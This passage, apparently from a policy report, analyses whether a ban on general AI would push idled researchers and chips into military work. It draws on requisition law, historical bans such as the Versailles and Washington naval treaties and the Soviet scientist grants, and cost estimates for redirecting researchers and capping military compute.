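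Once a mobilization begins, local governments can requisition equipment, buildings and other civilian property if military reserves run short. The 2010 law exempts homes and personal necessities but not data centers. Officials must return the property after use and pay for direct economic losses. Owners would be unlikely to stop a requisition in court.

The same law requires men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 to perform defense service if called. This service includes supporting military operations, so it could cover technical work. People called up don't have to become soldiers, and their employers keep paying their wages. The law exempts schoolteachers, pregnant women and several other groups, but not AI researchers.

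Some of the Chinese government's powers don't depend on mobilization. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and it lets intelligence officers requisition communications equipment, sites and buildings. Outsiders have little idea how often officials use these powers on AI companies.

The Chinese government also has less visible ways to obtain chips and researchers. State-controlled telecom companies own many of China's data centers, so officials could tell them to set aside chips for the military without requisitioning anything. Private companies need licenses, loans and official goodwill, so officials could pressure them too. Chinese law lets most employees quit with 30 days' notice, but people who have handled state secrets face a waiting period and limits on foreign travel. The press reported in 2025 that officials had told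 leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States. A researcher who turned down military work might therefore be unable to move abroad.

### How far do Chinese labs already serve the military?

China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to make civilian technology more useful to its armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s and has led the commission in charge of it since 2017. The policy encourages companies, universities and the military to share research, facilities and staff, and it opens more military contracts to private firms. Officials now use the term less often in public, but the policy seems to continue under other names.

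Procurement records suggest that China's military buys much of its AI. A 2025 CSET study covered 2,857 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defense groups and research institutes won the most contracts, but nearly three quarters of the 338 organizations with at least two awards were newer suppliers without reported state ownership. Secret contracts don't appear in such records, and few of these suppliers build frontier models, so the study is better evidence of how the military buys AI than of how closely it works with the leading labs.

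Evidence about the labs themselves is harder to interpret. In June 2025 a senior US official said that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in military procurement records. A few months earlier, Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's model. But anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the military could use them without the company's help. The US government put Z.ai on an export blacklist in January 2025, saying it had helped modernize China's military, which the company denied.

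Downloadable models reduce the need to conscript anyone. The Chinese military can already run good general models on its own chips and hire private firms to adapt them. After a ban it might want some frontier researchers for harder work, such as training models for cyber operations, but it could probably get them by contracting with their employers. A shortage of AI chips makes requisition more likely in China than in the United States. But fewer Chinese chips would stand idle, because civilian companies are short of them too.

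### Would governments seize or buy?

Since the Supreme Court's 1952 steel seizure case, a US president would need a law that clearly allowed the government to seize frontier AI resources. Some people expect seizure because they think of AI as a strategic weapon, and they argue that a president would not leave a million idle chips to the market while a rival was arming. Court awards against the US government usually come from a standing fund, so a president might take chips first and pay later without asking Congress for the money, though Congress would probably object.

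A treaty could indirectly lead to seizure. If a government took control of the largest data centers to enforce a ban, its armed forces would have easy access to the chips. MIRI's draft avoids this by leaving chips with their owners, and foreign inspectors would monitor the sites that the armed forces would most likely want.

In most situations, buying would be easier than conscription. It would keep the technicians at work, avoid years of lawsuits, and be unusually cheap in a glut. Recent administrations have also used the Defense Production Act (DPA) largely to pay companies. In October 2026 the Energy Department (2026) offered refineries up to $150 million under the act. At 50 cents an hour each, that would rent about 34,000 H100s for a year. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal year 2027, much of it for chemicals, minerals and missiles. Grabow (2026), in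 *The Defense Production Act*, criticizes presidents of both parties for using the law to subsidize favored industries. Data center owners who had lost their main customers would be eager for such subsidies.

The table gives rough chances of each kind of compulsion within two years of a ban. "Against the owner's will" excludes the routine priority ratings that the Pentagon attaches to ordinary purchases. The chances in the one-country column are for the country with the ban.

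| Event | Treaty case | One-country case |
|---|---|---|
| The US takes at least 10,000 idle H100-equivalents against the owner's will | 3% | 10% |
| The US drafts AI researchers | Under 1% | 2% |
| China formally requisitions that many idle chips | 3% | 8% |
| China formally calls up AI researchers | 2% | 5% |
| Chinese officials press a leading lab to put idle staff on military work | 40% | 70% |

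A company pause would hardly change the chances of any of these. A war over Taiwan would raise them all, and formal action in China most, because China would probably issue a mobilization order.

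## Where did people and equipment go after earlier bans and cancellations?

Earlier bans and cancellations rarely sent many idled people or machines into weapons work. Most scattered within about two years, unless an employer that wanted their particular skills already had money. The evidence is limited, and in four of the six cases the people affected already worked on weapons, unlike most frontier AI researchers.

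### German rocketry after Versailles

German rocketry is a popular example of an arms ban pushing talent into a weapon that the ban omitted. The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 left the German army with fewer than 300 light guns and almost no heavy artillery, but it did not mention rockets. Walter Dornberger, who ran the army's rocket program, later endorsed this explanation, writing in *The German V-2* (1963) that the Germans wanted a superior weapon "not prohibited to them by the Treaty of Versailles".

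The timing fits this story badly. The army did not begin to look into rockets until 1929, ten years after the treaty, and by then it was secretly breaking the treaty in other ways. Petersen (2005), in *Engineering Consent*, a history of the people who built the V-2 missile, calls the treaty's omission of rockets merely "an added bonus". In December 1930 the program's main sponsor, Karl Becker, suggested using rockets to deliver poison gas, which the treaty forbade. The legality of rockets was probably not why Becker chose them.

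Few of the rocket engineers seem to have been idled gun designers. Some of the gun designers had gone to Sweden, where the German arms maker Krupp continued its artillery work through the firm Bofors. The rocket program started in 1932 with four people, including Dornberger and a student, Wernher von Braun. About 300 people moved to a new base at Peenemünde in 1937, and the base employed about 17,000 at its peak in 1943. About 4,000 of them were soldiers with engineering training whom the army had released from front-line units. The army spent 300 million marks on the site, by Dornberger's count, because private industry had no interest in rockets.

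A second ban in the same story is closer to the AI case. Germany had several amateur rocket clubs in the early 1930s, and the army disliked their publicity. After Hitler took power in 1933, the army could suppress them. By the end of 1934, according to Petersen, it had either hired the clubs' leading experts or forced nearly all the clubs to close.

The experts had few alternatives during the Depression. Arthur Rudolph, an engineer, lived on unemployment insurance of 7.50 marks a week while he finished an engine for the army. The army then hired him for its test site, where the lowest salary was 2,400 marks a year, about six times his benefits. Some club members worked at the electrical company Siemens before joining Peenemünde. The army rejected Rudolf Nebel, the best-known organizer, for exaggerating results and seeking publicity.

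This is the clearest case of a government closing a civilian field and taking its experts into weapons work. But few people were involved, since the army's rocket staff had reached only 78 by the mid-1930s. The army was also almost the only employer for rocket experts, which the Pentagon would not be for AI experts after a general-AI ban.

### From battlecruisers to aircraft carriers

On February 8, 1922, two days after five naval powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States suspended work on 14 battleships and battlecruisers. JFK+50's *In Anticipation of Naval Treaty Ratification* (2022) cites a New York Tribune report that the Navy would finish only three of them as warships. These were the battleship West Virginia and two battlecruiser hulls, which the treaty allowed the Navy to turn into the aircraft carriers Lexington and Saratoga.

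The Navy canceled the other four battlecruisers in August 1923 and scrapped them, according to the Naval Historical Center. The battleship Washington was nearly 76% complete when work stopped. The Navy tested weapons on it and sank it as a gunnery target in 1924, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington (BB-47), construction canceled 1922*.

Converting the two hulls took years, although the Navy already had suitable engines, shipyards and crews. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Saratoga V (CV-3)* dates the conversion order to July 1922 and the ship's commissioning to November 1927. Carriers later replaced battleships as the most important warships, so the treaty moved two expensive hulls into a more important type of weapon than the one it restricted, though nobody could be sure of that in 1922.

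Many naval workers lost their jobs. The Naval Gun Shop in Washington laid off 1,350 people on February 9, according to a Library of Congress photo caption reproduced in Last Stand on Zombie Island's *100 Years Ago* (2022). The Brooklyn Navy Yard, which had been building two of the canceled battleships, employed 3,641 people that August, down from 16,704 in December 1918. *The BNY in the Inter-War Era* (Stobo, 2004) attributes the fall to the treaty, but the end of World War I must explain a large part of it. The Navy had already cut the working week from six days to five to spread the remaining work, and its assistant secretary could only hope that private industry would hire the rest. The yard relied on repair work until 1926, when it started building a cruiser.

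The yard could have built cruisers sooner, since the treaty limited their size but not their number. The treaty also did not limit destroyers or submarines. Japan took advantage of this and built 410,467 tons of warships between 1920 and 1932, according to Stobo. The United States built 197,670 tons, even though the treaty allowed it a larger fleet of battleships and carriers than Japan's. Both countries were free to build the unrestricted ships, so how much they built depended on how much their governments wanted to spend, and the American presidents of the 1920s wanted to save money.

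### Biological weapons laboratories

In November 1969 President Nixon ended American work on offensive biological weapons. The Army then had to find new users for its laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland, which had 1,792 civilian employees, and at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, which had about 300. GAO's *Problems Associated With Converting Defense Research Facilities To Meet Different Needs* compares what happened at the two sites.

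The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took over the Pine Bluff site. It had already planned a center to study the safety of food and drugs, and it could start paying within months. It asked for the site in January 1971 and arranged to keep all the scientists and technicians and most of the other staff.

Fort Detrick was more widely admired than Pine Bluff, but no one had agreed to take it over. Scientific panels called it a national asset and suggested that its staff work on cancer. The federal health department was interested, but after more than a year it still had no firm plan and no budget. It also disliked the association with germ warfare and wanted a new name for the site and a separate access road.

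Meanwhile, the staff shrank to 975 by April 1971 and to 570 by December. Of those 570, 423 worked in support services and the other 147 were due to join the Army's medical service, which continued defensive research. Twenty people had moved to the Department of Agriculture to study plant diseases, and some had transferred to the Army's Dugway and Edgewood sites, but most of the scientists had gone elsewhere.

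Nixon announced the conversion to cancer research in October 1971, too late to keep most of the scientists. According to DeVine's *Frederick National Laboratory Celebrates 40 Years*, the new center opened in June 1972 with 21 employees and had 193 after three months. It took over 67 buildings, by the National Cancer Institute's count, and Litton Bionetics, a private company, ran it under a $10 million government contract. The Cancer Letter's *Frederick Center Should Have Top Scientist As Director* reports that a later review found the center useful as a supplier of products and services, which was less than Nixon had intended.

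The Soviet Union, by contrast, signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and, within about two years, set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug and vaccine organization that secretly developed weapons. The convention permits defensive research and has no inspection system, so vaccine work was good cover. By the late 1980s the whole Soviet program employed tens of thousands of people, mostly at state expense. Some were young biologists who learned the real purpose of their work only after taking the job.

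The ban freed about 2,000 people in the United States and apparently none in the Soviet Union. Under an AI treaty with weak inspections, one country might likewise release its experts while another was secretly hiring.

### Nuclear laboratories without nuclear tests

The United States stopped nuclear testing in the fall of 1992, initially for nine months, and President Clinton then extended the halt. The weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore lost their most important experiment, but the weapons stayed in service and the government still wanted experts to confirm that they would work.

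The Energy Department already paid for the laboratories, and in 1993 Congress told it to set up a program to maintain the weapons without tests. By the mid-1990s the program spent roughly $4 billion a year on simulations, laboratory experiments and upkeep. In late 1996 a new computer at Sandia, a third weapons laboratory, became the first to perform a trillion calculations per second. El Capitan, the weapons supercomputer mentioned earlier, is more than a million times as fast.

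Some laboratory staff left through buyouts and layoffs in the 1990s, but most of the weapons designers stayed. The Nevada test site lost far more of its workforce, because simulations didn't require specialists in drilling shafts and preparing underground explosions.

The government had a political reason to spend so much. The laboratory directors could have seriously damaged a test-ban treaty by telling senators that the weapons would become unreliable, and the new program made the directors more willing to support one. After a general-AI ban, a government might also pay to keep its best research teams together in case the ban collapsed. Those teams might do defense work in the meantime, even if that was not why the government paid them.

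### The Super Collider

Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator under construction in Texas, in October 1993, after the project had spent about $2 billion (Riordan 2016, *A bridge too far*). The American Institute of Physics reported at the time that the energy secretary expected the decision to affect about 15,000 jobs nationwide. According to Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was*, 13,000 jobs linked to the project never materialized, which suggests that about 2,000 people lost existing jobs.

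About half of the project's scientists left physics, according to a 1994 *Science* magazine survey cited by *Scientific American*. Some became financial analysts. Others hoped to work at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. The Scientist's *Notebook* described American physicists turning to CERN's planned Large Hadron Collider soon after the cancellation. The United States later agreed to contribute about $531 million to the collider, which did not produce collisions until 2009.

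Weapons laboratories were an obvious alternative for physicists, but there is little sign that many went there. The laboratories were cutting staff after the Cold War, while banks were hiring people with mathematical skills. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether the physicists would have accepted weapons work if offered it, but it suggests that people with skills like those of frontier researchers can move into a different, well-paid industry within about a year.

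The equipment was harder to reuse. The project had dug almost 15 miles of tunnel with little other use, and The Harvard Crimson (2013) noted that the project's abandoned buildings were still visible 20 years later.

### China's mining ban

Bitcoin miners earn new coins by running specialized computers that compete to add records to the currency's public ledger. In early 2021 China had about 45% of the world's mining power. The central government called for a crackdown in May, several provinces ordered mines to close in June, and the government banned mining nationwide in September.

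The world's total mining power fell by about half between May and early July, then recovered by the end of the year. Many owners shipped their machines abroad. According to researchers at the University of Cambridge, the American share of mining rose from about 17% in April 2021 to 38% in January 2022. Kazakhstan's share more than doubled by August, but the country soon ran short of electricity and restricted supply to miners, so some machines had to move again. The owners and the foreign companies that provided space and power paid for all of this themselves.

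Some mining continued in secret in China. In the Cambridge figures, China's share fell to zero in July and August 2021, then returned to about 22% in September. Mining is unlikely to have recovered that fast, and miners had probably hidden their locations for a while and then stopped. Total mining power worldwide in January 2022 was close to its level before the ban, so with a share of just over 20%, China still had roughly half of its earlier capacity, or slightly less. This estimate is rough because the researchers inferred locations from internet addresses, which miners can disguise.

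Most bitcoin-mining machines use chips that can do only one kind of calculation, so defense programs had no use for them. Their owners could only mine elsewhere, mine secretly, sell the machines to other miners, or scrap them.

### What the cases have in common

The table compares the cases on three possible explanations for where people and machines went. It lists Pine Bluff and Fort Detrick separately, as it does the army's suppression of amateur rocketry and the treaty restrictions on artillery.

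| Case | Lawful work close to the old work | Funder ready within a year | Good openings abroad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German artillery, 1919 | Rockets | No | Some | Rocket program came ten years later and hired mostly other people |
| US warships, 1922 | Carriers, cruisers | For two carriers | Few | Most unfinished ships scrapped, many workers laid off |
| German amateur rocketry, 1933 | Army rockets | Yes | Few | Army hired the leading experts |
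| Pine Bluff, 1969 | Drug and food safety | Yes, once the site was on offer | Few | Scientists stayed |
| Fort Detrick, 1969 | Vaccines, cancer research | No | Few | Most scientists left |
| Soviet biological program, 1972 | Vaccines | Yes | None | Secret weapons work grew |
| US nuclear laboratories, 1992 | Simulation | Yes | None | Most weapons designers stayed |
| Super Collider, 1993 | Other accelerators | No | CERN | About half the scientists left physics |
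| Chinese mining, 2021 | None | Private hosts abroad | Many | Machines moved abroad or ran secretly |

Lawful work close to the old work was available in every case except mining, so it can't explain why the results differed. It was probably necessary for keeping a team together, but it wasn't enough. The presence of a ready funder explains more of the difference. Where a funder wanted the same skills, the experts mostly stayed or moved into its program. Pine Bluff and Fort Detrick are the best comparison, because the same presidential decision affected both and their scientists had similar skills. But Fort Detrick also had six times as many staff, and a big site is harder to place with a single new user.

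Openings abroad drew people and equipment mainly when there was no good option at home. Physicists looked to CERN because no comparable American machine would be built, and cryptocurrency miners shipped their computers abroad because they couldn't legally run them in China.

A fourth explanation, whether military budgets were growing or shrinking, fits the cases about as well as the presence of a ready funder. The American military was shrinking in 1922, in the early 1970s and in 1993, and it let most of the experts go. The German and Soviet governments were expanding their armed forces, which took experts in. The nuclear laboratories are the exception, since they kept most of their designers despite the end of the Cold War. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of a ready funder from the effect of a military buildup.

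### Would other cases change the picture?

These cases are famous, and such cases tend to have dramatic outcomes. Knowing that the staff stayed also makes it easy to conclude that a funder was ready. Other closures provide a partial check, especially three that GAO described because such conversions had produced mixed results.

- **San Francisco.** The Defense Department decided to close a Navy radiation laboratory at the end of 1969. The health department showed interest in June but gave up in August. Many employees and much of the equipment had already gone, and it lacked the budget and positions to take the rest.
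- **Boston.** NASA no longer needed an electronics laboratory just as the Department of Transportation was looking for one. The department took over the building and most of the staff in July 1970.
- **Mississippi.** NASA found new users for a rocket test site, including environmental programs, but most of its skilled workers did not get jobs in them.

The first two closures fit the pattern. The third shows that a funder may want a site but not the people who worked there. That could easily happen after a general-AI ban, since an agency could rent a data center to run office software without hiring anyone who had trained a frontier model.

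Some talent moved to another country's government after Canada canceled the Avro Arrow, a jet fighter, in February 1959. The manufacturer laid off about 14,000 people the same day. Within months NASA hired about 30 of the company's engineers, who became important to the American program to put people in space. They were about 0.2% of those laid off, so even a small share of displaced workers can matter a great deal to the program that hires them.

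The share of idled people who moved into new weapons programs was probably lower than the famous cases suggest. Historians write about the V-2 and the Saratoga because they were built, while thousands of engineers who changed careers left few records.

### How AI differs

The biggest difference from the earlier cases is that private companies own most frontier AI and have paying customers for it. Governments had funded most of the work in every case except mining and the amateur rocket clubs, so when the funding stopped, most people lost their income or needed a new public sponsor. After a ban, a frontier lab could keep selling access to its existing models. The first funder ready would often be the lab itself or another technology company, and if the historical pattern held, most people would stay in civilian work.

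Civilian demand would protect some workers better than others. The nuclear laboratories kept their weapons designers, but the test site lost many of its workers. A general-AI ban would similarly be hardest on people who specialize in very large training runs. They would be least able to refuse a defense job, but defense programs would have little use for their main skill.

Idle AI chips would also be easier to reuse than the equipment in these cases. A battlecruiser took five years to convert, and bitcoin-mining machines could not be converted. A lab could switch a training cluster to inference for civilian or military users within days. Because owners could still use their chips legally at home, they would have less reason than bitcoin miners to send them abroad or run them secretly.

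AI chips would also be harder to move or hide than bitcoin machines. A typical bitcoin machine weighs about 15 kilograms and can run in a shed, while a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips weighs well over a tonne and needs liquid cooling. Still, China's experience suggests that a ban would not stop all forbidden work, particularly at smaller sites. Chips used secretly for banned training would not be available to lawful defense programs, although the secret user could be a military.

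The Pentagon's growing interest in AI suggests that more people and equipment would move into defense than did after the earlier American bans and cancellations. In 1993 the weapons laboratories had little reason to recruit particle physicists, but in 2026 the Pentagon is recruiting software engineers and signing contracts with frontier labs. A ban in one country would probably resemble the German and Soviet cases in this respect more than the Super Collider, because the government would fear falling behind. A treaty that eased tensions might resemble the 1920s more closely, when American leaders left much of their permitted shipbuilding undone.

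Defense programs would also have to move quickly. Fort Detrick lost almost half of its staff in 17 months while agencies discussed what to do with it, and most of those employees had neither the savings nor the job offers of a frontier researcher. An established contractor with an approved budget could make offers in the first weeks after a ban, as the FDA did soon after the Army began to clear out Pine Bluff. If a new government laboratory had to wait for Congress to fund it, most of the people it wanted would probably have taken other jobs by then.

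## Could a ban steer people and chips away from weapons work?

A government could keep some idled researchers out of weapons work by paying them to do something else, and the payments would be small compared with what frontier labs now spend on chips. Keeping idle chips from the armed forces would be harder, because the American and Chinese governments would both have reasons to refuse such a restriction. MIRI's draft includes neither measure. The best evidence on such payments comes from the former Soviet Union, where Western governments spent two decades trying to keep weapons scientists in peaceful research.

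### Grants for Soviet weapons scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, somewhere between 30,000 and 75,000 senior scientists worked at its institutes for missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Many lost their state-funded work or took deep pay cuts, and Western governments feared that some would sell their knowledge to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. It began funding civilian projects in 1994, and a sister center in Ukraine followed a year later.

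GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) describes how the grants worked. A team of scientists sent a proposal through its institute to its own government, which had to approve it and certify that the senior members had weapons expertise. Donor governments then chose which to fund. American reviewers checked each proposal for scientific merit and possible military uses, and wanted senior weapons scientists to make up at least half the team. They rejected a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because it could also have launched several warheads. Once a project began, the center paid the scientists through their personal bank accounts after checking the institute's quarterly financial reports.

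Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day. ISTC's *Annual Report 2012* counts 75,180 scientists who had received $541 million in grants since 1994, or about $7,200 each. Including equipment, travel and overhead, the center's 2,764 projects cost $868 million.

The average grant was small partly because most scientists took part for only some of the year. In 2000, 75% of the senior scientists on American-funded projects worked on them for four and a half months or less. Money was also short. Before one board meeting in 2001, the State Department found 92 proposals that met its criteria but funded only 31.

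### Did the grants make a difference?

To measure the effect of Western aid, Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes between November 2002 and January 2003. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball, reports that 12% of those with Western grants would consider it, compared with 25% of those without.

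Half of the sample had received Western grants, so the gap is too wide to be a sampling accident. But donors did not award grants at random, and the scientists who won them probably had better careers and more Western contacts, so they might have been less tempted by Iran anyway. The fairest comparison would be with people who applied and were refused, but these made up only 12% of the sample, or about 72 people. Ball and Gerber's conference paper, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, offers some evidence that the Western money itself mattered. Russian grants, which presumably also went to successful scientists, did not make people less willing to go.

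The survey also missed many of the people who worried Western governments most. Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy refused to let the researchers into its institutes, and Gerber and Ball say in *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (2008) that their sample left out scientists in the military-industrial complex. Some respondents had done weapons-related research elsewhere, and they were as willing to leave as the others.

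The effect on AI researchers would probably be smaller. An idled AI researcher could take a legal and fairly respectable job at a local defense company, while a Russian physicist who moved to North Korea had to leave home and work for a hostile dictatorship. The Russian grants also paid about five times the average wage, and no government is likely to offer five times the average wage in Silicon Valley.

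### Did the money support weapons institutes?

The main criticism of the ISTC is that it helped the weapons institutes survive. Its agreements let scientists do other research for their institutes when they weren't working on its projects, including nuclear weapons research in Russia. Auditors could see only the civilian project's records and had to give 20 to 35 days' notice before visiting. The National Academies cite a 1995 GAO warning that scientists with ISTC grants might still be doing some weapons research.

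Audits of two similar US Energy Department programs suggest that they often failed to move scientists out of weapons work. One program had employed 370 people in Russia's closed nuclear cities. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001) found that most of its scientists still worked on Russia's weapons of mass destruction and drew a Russian state salary. For the projects GAO could check, *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) found that the other program had paid about 6,450 people, more than half of whom had never claimed any weapons experience. Officials at ten institutes told the auditors that the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists.

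In The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* (2011), the former Pentagon official Henry Sokolski argues that supporting weapons institutes probably undid any good the ISTC had done. Matthew Bunn of Harvard University replies that in the 1990s the center gave "a lifeline" to people who might otherwise have been desperate enough to sell their skills. Both may be right, but about different years. Russian state funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, so the early grants probably mattered a lot. By 2007 laboratory officials in Russia and Ukraine saw little danger that scientists would leave for hostile countries, but the payments continued.

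Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the ISTC. According to Schweitzer (2012), Russian officials thought the country no longer needed foreign aid programs that reached into its security establishment. The ISTC says its last Russian projects ended in December 2014. It had by then moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan.

A program for AI researchers could run into Sokolski's problem if it paid labs instead of people. A lab with a grant to keep 200 researchers on medical projects could use the money it saved to staff a defense contract. Full-time grants to individuals, on condition that they do no weapons work, would be harder to misuse. American law offers a partial model, since Congress barred one Energy Department program after 1999 from paying anyone still working on chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles.

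### How MIRI's draft uses the precedent

Scher and colleagues cite the ISTC as evidence that pay can complement penalties, but they want to stop former frontier researchers from returning to banned work. Under Article IX of their draft, each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighboring fields and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, perhaps with the home government watching. The coalition could also monitor these former researchers' employment and place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organizations, such as former AI labs. The book version, on the If Anyone Builds It website, would add monitoring of researchers' "whereabouts."

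None of this would stop a researcher from moving into lawful weapons work. Inspectors might even welcome the move, because someone with a good salary at a missile contractor has less reason to join a secret superintelligence project. Scher and colleagues also cite Project Overcast as a precedent for paying researchers to serve the state's interests. It brought German rocket engineers to the United States after World War II, and they went on to build missiles for the US Army.

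The audits might unintentionally discourage some moves into defense. A contractor that hired a whole team from a frontier lab could look like a banned research project, so it might have to admit Chinese auditors. The draft promises lighter checks for data centers at sensitive sites, but not for research teams. The Pentagon would probably refuse to let the auditors in, but some contractors might hire fewer people from the labs to avoid the dispute.

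### What it would cost to pay AI researchers

Suppose governments offered 5,000 researchers $350,000 a year for ten years to work on AI safety or civilian science. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, based on the 2,708 people credited on six leading models and an allowance for companies that publish no such lists. The salary is the one assumed earlier for a good civilian offer after a ban.

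The program would cost $1.75 billion a year in salaries, or $17.5 billion over the decade. At its third-quarter 2026 pace of almost $10 billion a quarter, Anthropic alone would spend that ten-year total on compute and infrastructure in a little over five months.

The table varies the assumptions and ignores inflation. The row that includes project costs adds 60% to salaries, the same ratio as at the ISTC. The smallest group size comes from a 2025 estimate by David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI lab, that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge compute budget to build a frontier model.

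| People paid | Salary | Ten-year cost | Same amount in Anthropic's compute spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | $700,000 | $1.1 billion | 10 days |
| 2,100 | $350,000 | $7.4 billion | 2 months |
| 5,000 | $350,000 | $17.5 billion | 5 months |
| 5,000, with project costs | $350,000 | $28 billion | 8 months |
| 5,000 | $700,000 | $35 billion | 11 months |

The program looks more expensive if its only purpose is to keep people out of weapons work. By the earlier estimates, at most about 700 researchers would be both idle and willing to take a defense job. Paying 5,000 people to divert those 700 would cost $2.5 million a year per person diverted. Limiting offers to idle researchers, of whom there are 2,100 in the high estimate, would cut that to about $1 million, but some researchers might quit civilian jobs to qualify.

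The 2020 survey suggests that interesting projects and access to computing would also help attract people. A program could rent 10,000 idle H100s for its researchers for about $44 million a year at the distressed rate of 50 cents an hour per chip. But it would need to approve projects quickly. In 2007 the Energy Department's program had $30 million in unspent funds, more than its appropriation for the year, partly because reviews were slow.

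A generous program that started within weeks might reduce the number of researchers willing to take defense jobs by a quarter to a half. The upper figure uses the gap in Ball and Gerber's survey without adjustment. Few governments would object to paying for civilian science, though legislators might resist supporting people who had made millions from company shares. But if a government had banned general AI while its rivals continued, its defense ministry would want the same researchers and would probably oppose the program.

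### Keeping chips from the armed forces

A treaty could cap the number of chips that armed forces and intelligence agencies own or rent. With a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents, a country could still do all the narrow training, surveillance, drone simulation and weapons physics estimated earlier, which together need about 72,000. The cap would mainly limit office and cyber agents. To restrict surveillance or drone training, the cap would have to be a few thousand chips, but the El Capitan supercomputer alone has more than 40,000 processors that can run AI.

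A military cap would cost little money but require intrusive checks. Inspectors who measure bandwidth can tell whether chips are running a model or training a large one, but not whether the customer is military. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of its chips' work to show that too few chip-hours remain for a banned training run. To enforce a military cap, the register would also have to list the customers, including intelligence agencies. The United States would probably object most, because it has far more chips than China and an equal cap would restrict it first.

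Governments could instead order owners to switch off every chip that had no civilian customer. MIRI's draft requires this only where inspectors can't verify what the chips are doing. If an H100 rents for 50 cents an hour and uses 15 cents of electricity, its owner would lose about $3,100 a year by switching it off. That comes to $1.8 billion a year for the low estimate of 0.6 million idle chips and $23 billion for the high estimate of 7.5 million. Owners would want compensation. Unless the order also covered military use, the armed forces could still outbid civilian customers for the chips left running. A government could also switch the idle chips back on in a crisis, so a rival might see them as a military reserve.

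Destroying the chips would keep them from the armed forces for good. Scher and colleagues considered this because a country without chips or chip factories might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to stop a race to superintelligence. They decided that inspectors could track chips well enough to let people keep using them. Replacing the idle chips with new H100s at about $31,000 each would cost $19 billion in the low estimate and $233 billion in the high one. Three years of income from the chips at glut prices would be worth much less, about $5.5 billion to $69 billion, and a court might base compensation on a figure in between.

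Destroying chips would also accomplish little if factories kept making them. The draft would let the coalition limit annual production. The United States would still have the most to lose from destroying chips, because it has most of the world's AI compute. China might welcome the loss of American chips, but it is short of its own and would be reluctant to destroy any.

### Limits on particular weapons

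A ban could also reduce the flow of people and chips into weapons work by limiting which weapons idled researchers could build. Scher and colleagues cite a treaty protocol that forbids lasers specifically designed to blind people, though they cite it as a precedent for stopping superintelligence. Governments could write a similar rule against drones that choose and attack people without a human decision.

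A rule against autonomous weapons would cost little money, but inspectors would struggle to enforce it because the difference between a drone that needs an operator's permission to fire and one that doesn't may be a few lines of code. In UN talks on these weapons, the United States and Russia have long resisted a binding treaty, while China has supported banning the use of a narrowly defined class of them. Even if all three signed a treaty, contractors would still need researchers for drones that require an operator's permission.

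Cyber programs, the best fit for frontier researchers, would be even harder to limit. A pledge to spare power grids and hospitals would rule out some targets, but the agencies would still want people who can train a model to hack. Governments could shift their effort to whatever the treaty left unrestricted, as they did with warships after 1922.

A more unusual limit would be to design AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. Scher and Thiergart suggest this and think it is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research. If an agreement covered weapons design, these systems' refusals could affect military AI agents, the largest potential use of idle chips. But armed forces could download an open model and retrain it, often with too little compute to need approval under MIRI's draft. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also suggests that the US government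 would strongly resist buying models that refuse military work.

### The case against steering

These measures could make a ban much harder to agree on. Scher and colleagues write that an agreement must accommodate the strategic interests of the United States and China. Military leaders who have to give up better general-purpose models will want something in return, and negotiators could easily offer them freedom to build narrow military AI. If superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, moving a few hundred more people into drone and cyber programs would do little harm compared with what a treaty that stops it would prevent.

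But that concession could also weaken the treaty. If American inspectors saw China's best AI researchers move to secret military laboratories, they would have good reason to wonder whether the work was narrow. So even though a government would reject any limit on weapons, it might accept a civilian research program for its top few hundred researchers if its rival did the same.

Tracking researchers also threatens their freedom. Under MIRI's draft, people who had broken no law could face interviews by a foreign government and years of monitoring. Those interviews would give intelligence officers from both countries an excellent chance to recruit spies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that a race to superintelligence could concentrate far more power, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. They propose narrow legal authority, international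 controls and transparency as safeguards.

That argument is much weaker when the purpose is to keep people out of legal jobs. Preventing human extinction might justify interviewing a few thousand researchers, but it is hard to see why a democracy should monitor them to keep them from working on missile defense. Most respondents in Ball and Gerber's survey favored controls on weapons researchers who wanted to work abroad, which suggests that experts may accept some limits on dangerous knowledge. But those controls would not have stopped anyone from working for their own country's military.

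Monitoring could even increase the flow into defense. To enforce the research ban, each government would stay in touch with its leading AI experts and keep a list of where they worked and what they could do. That list would be very useful to a defense ministry that wanted to recruit them or press their employers into military contracts. Voluntary grants would not require such a list, since researchers could apply themselves.
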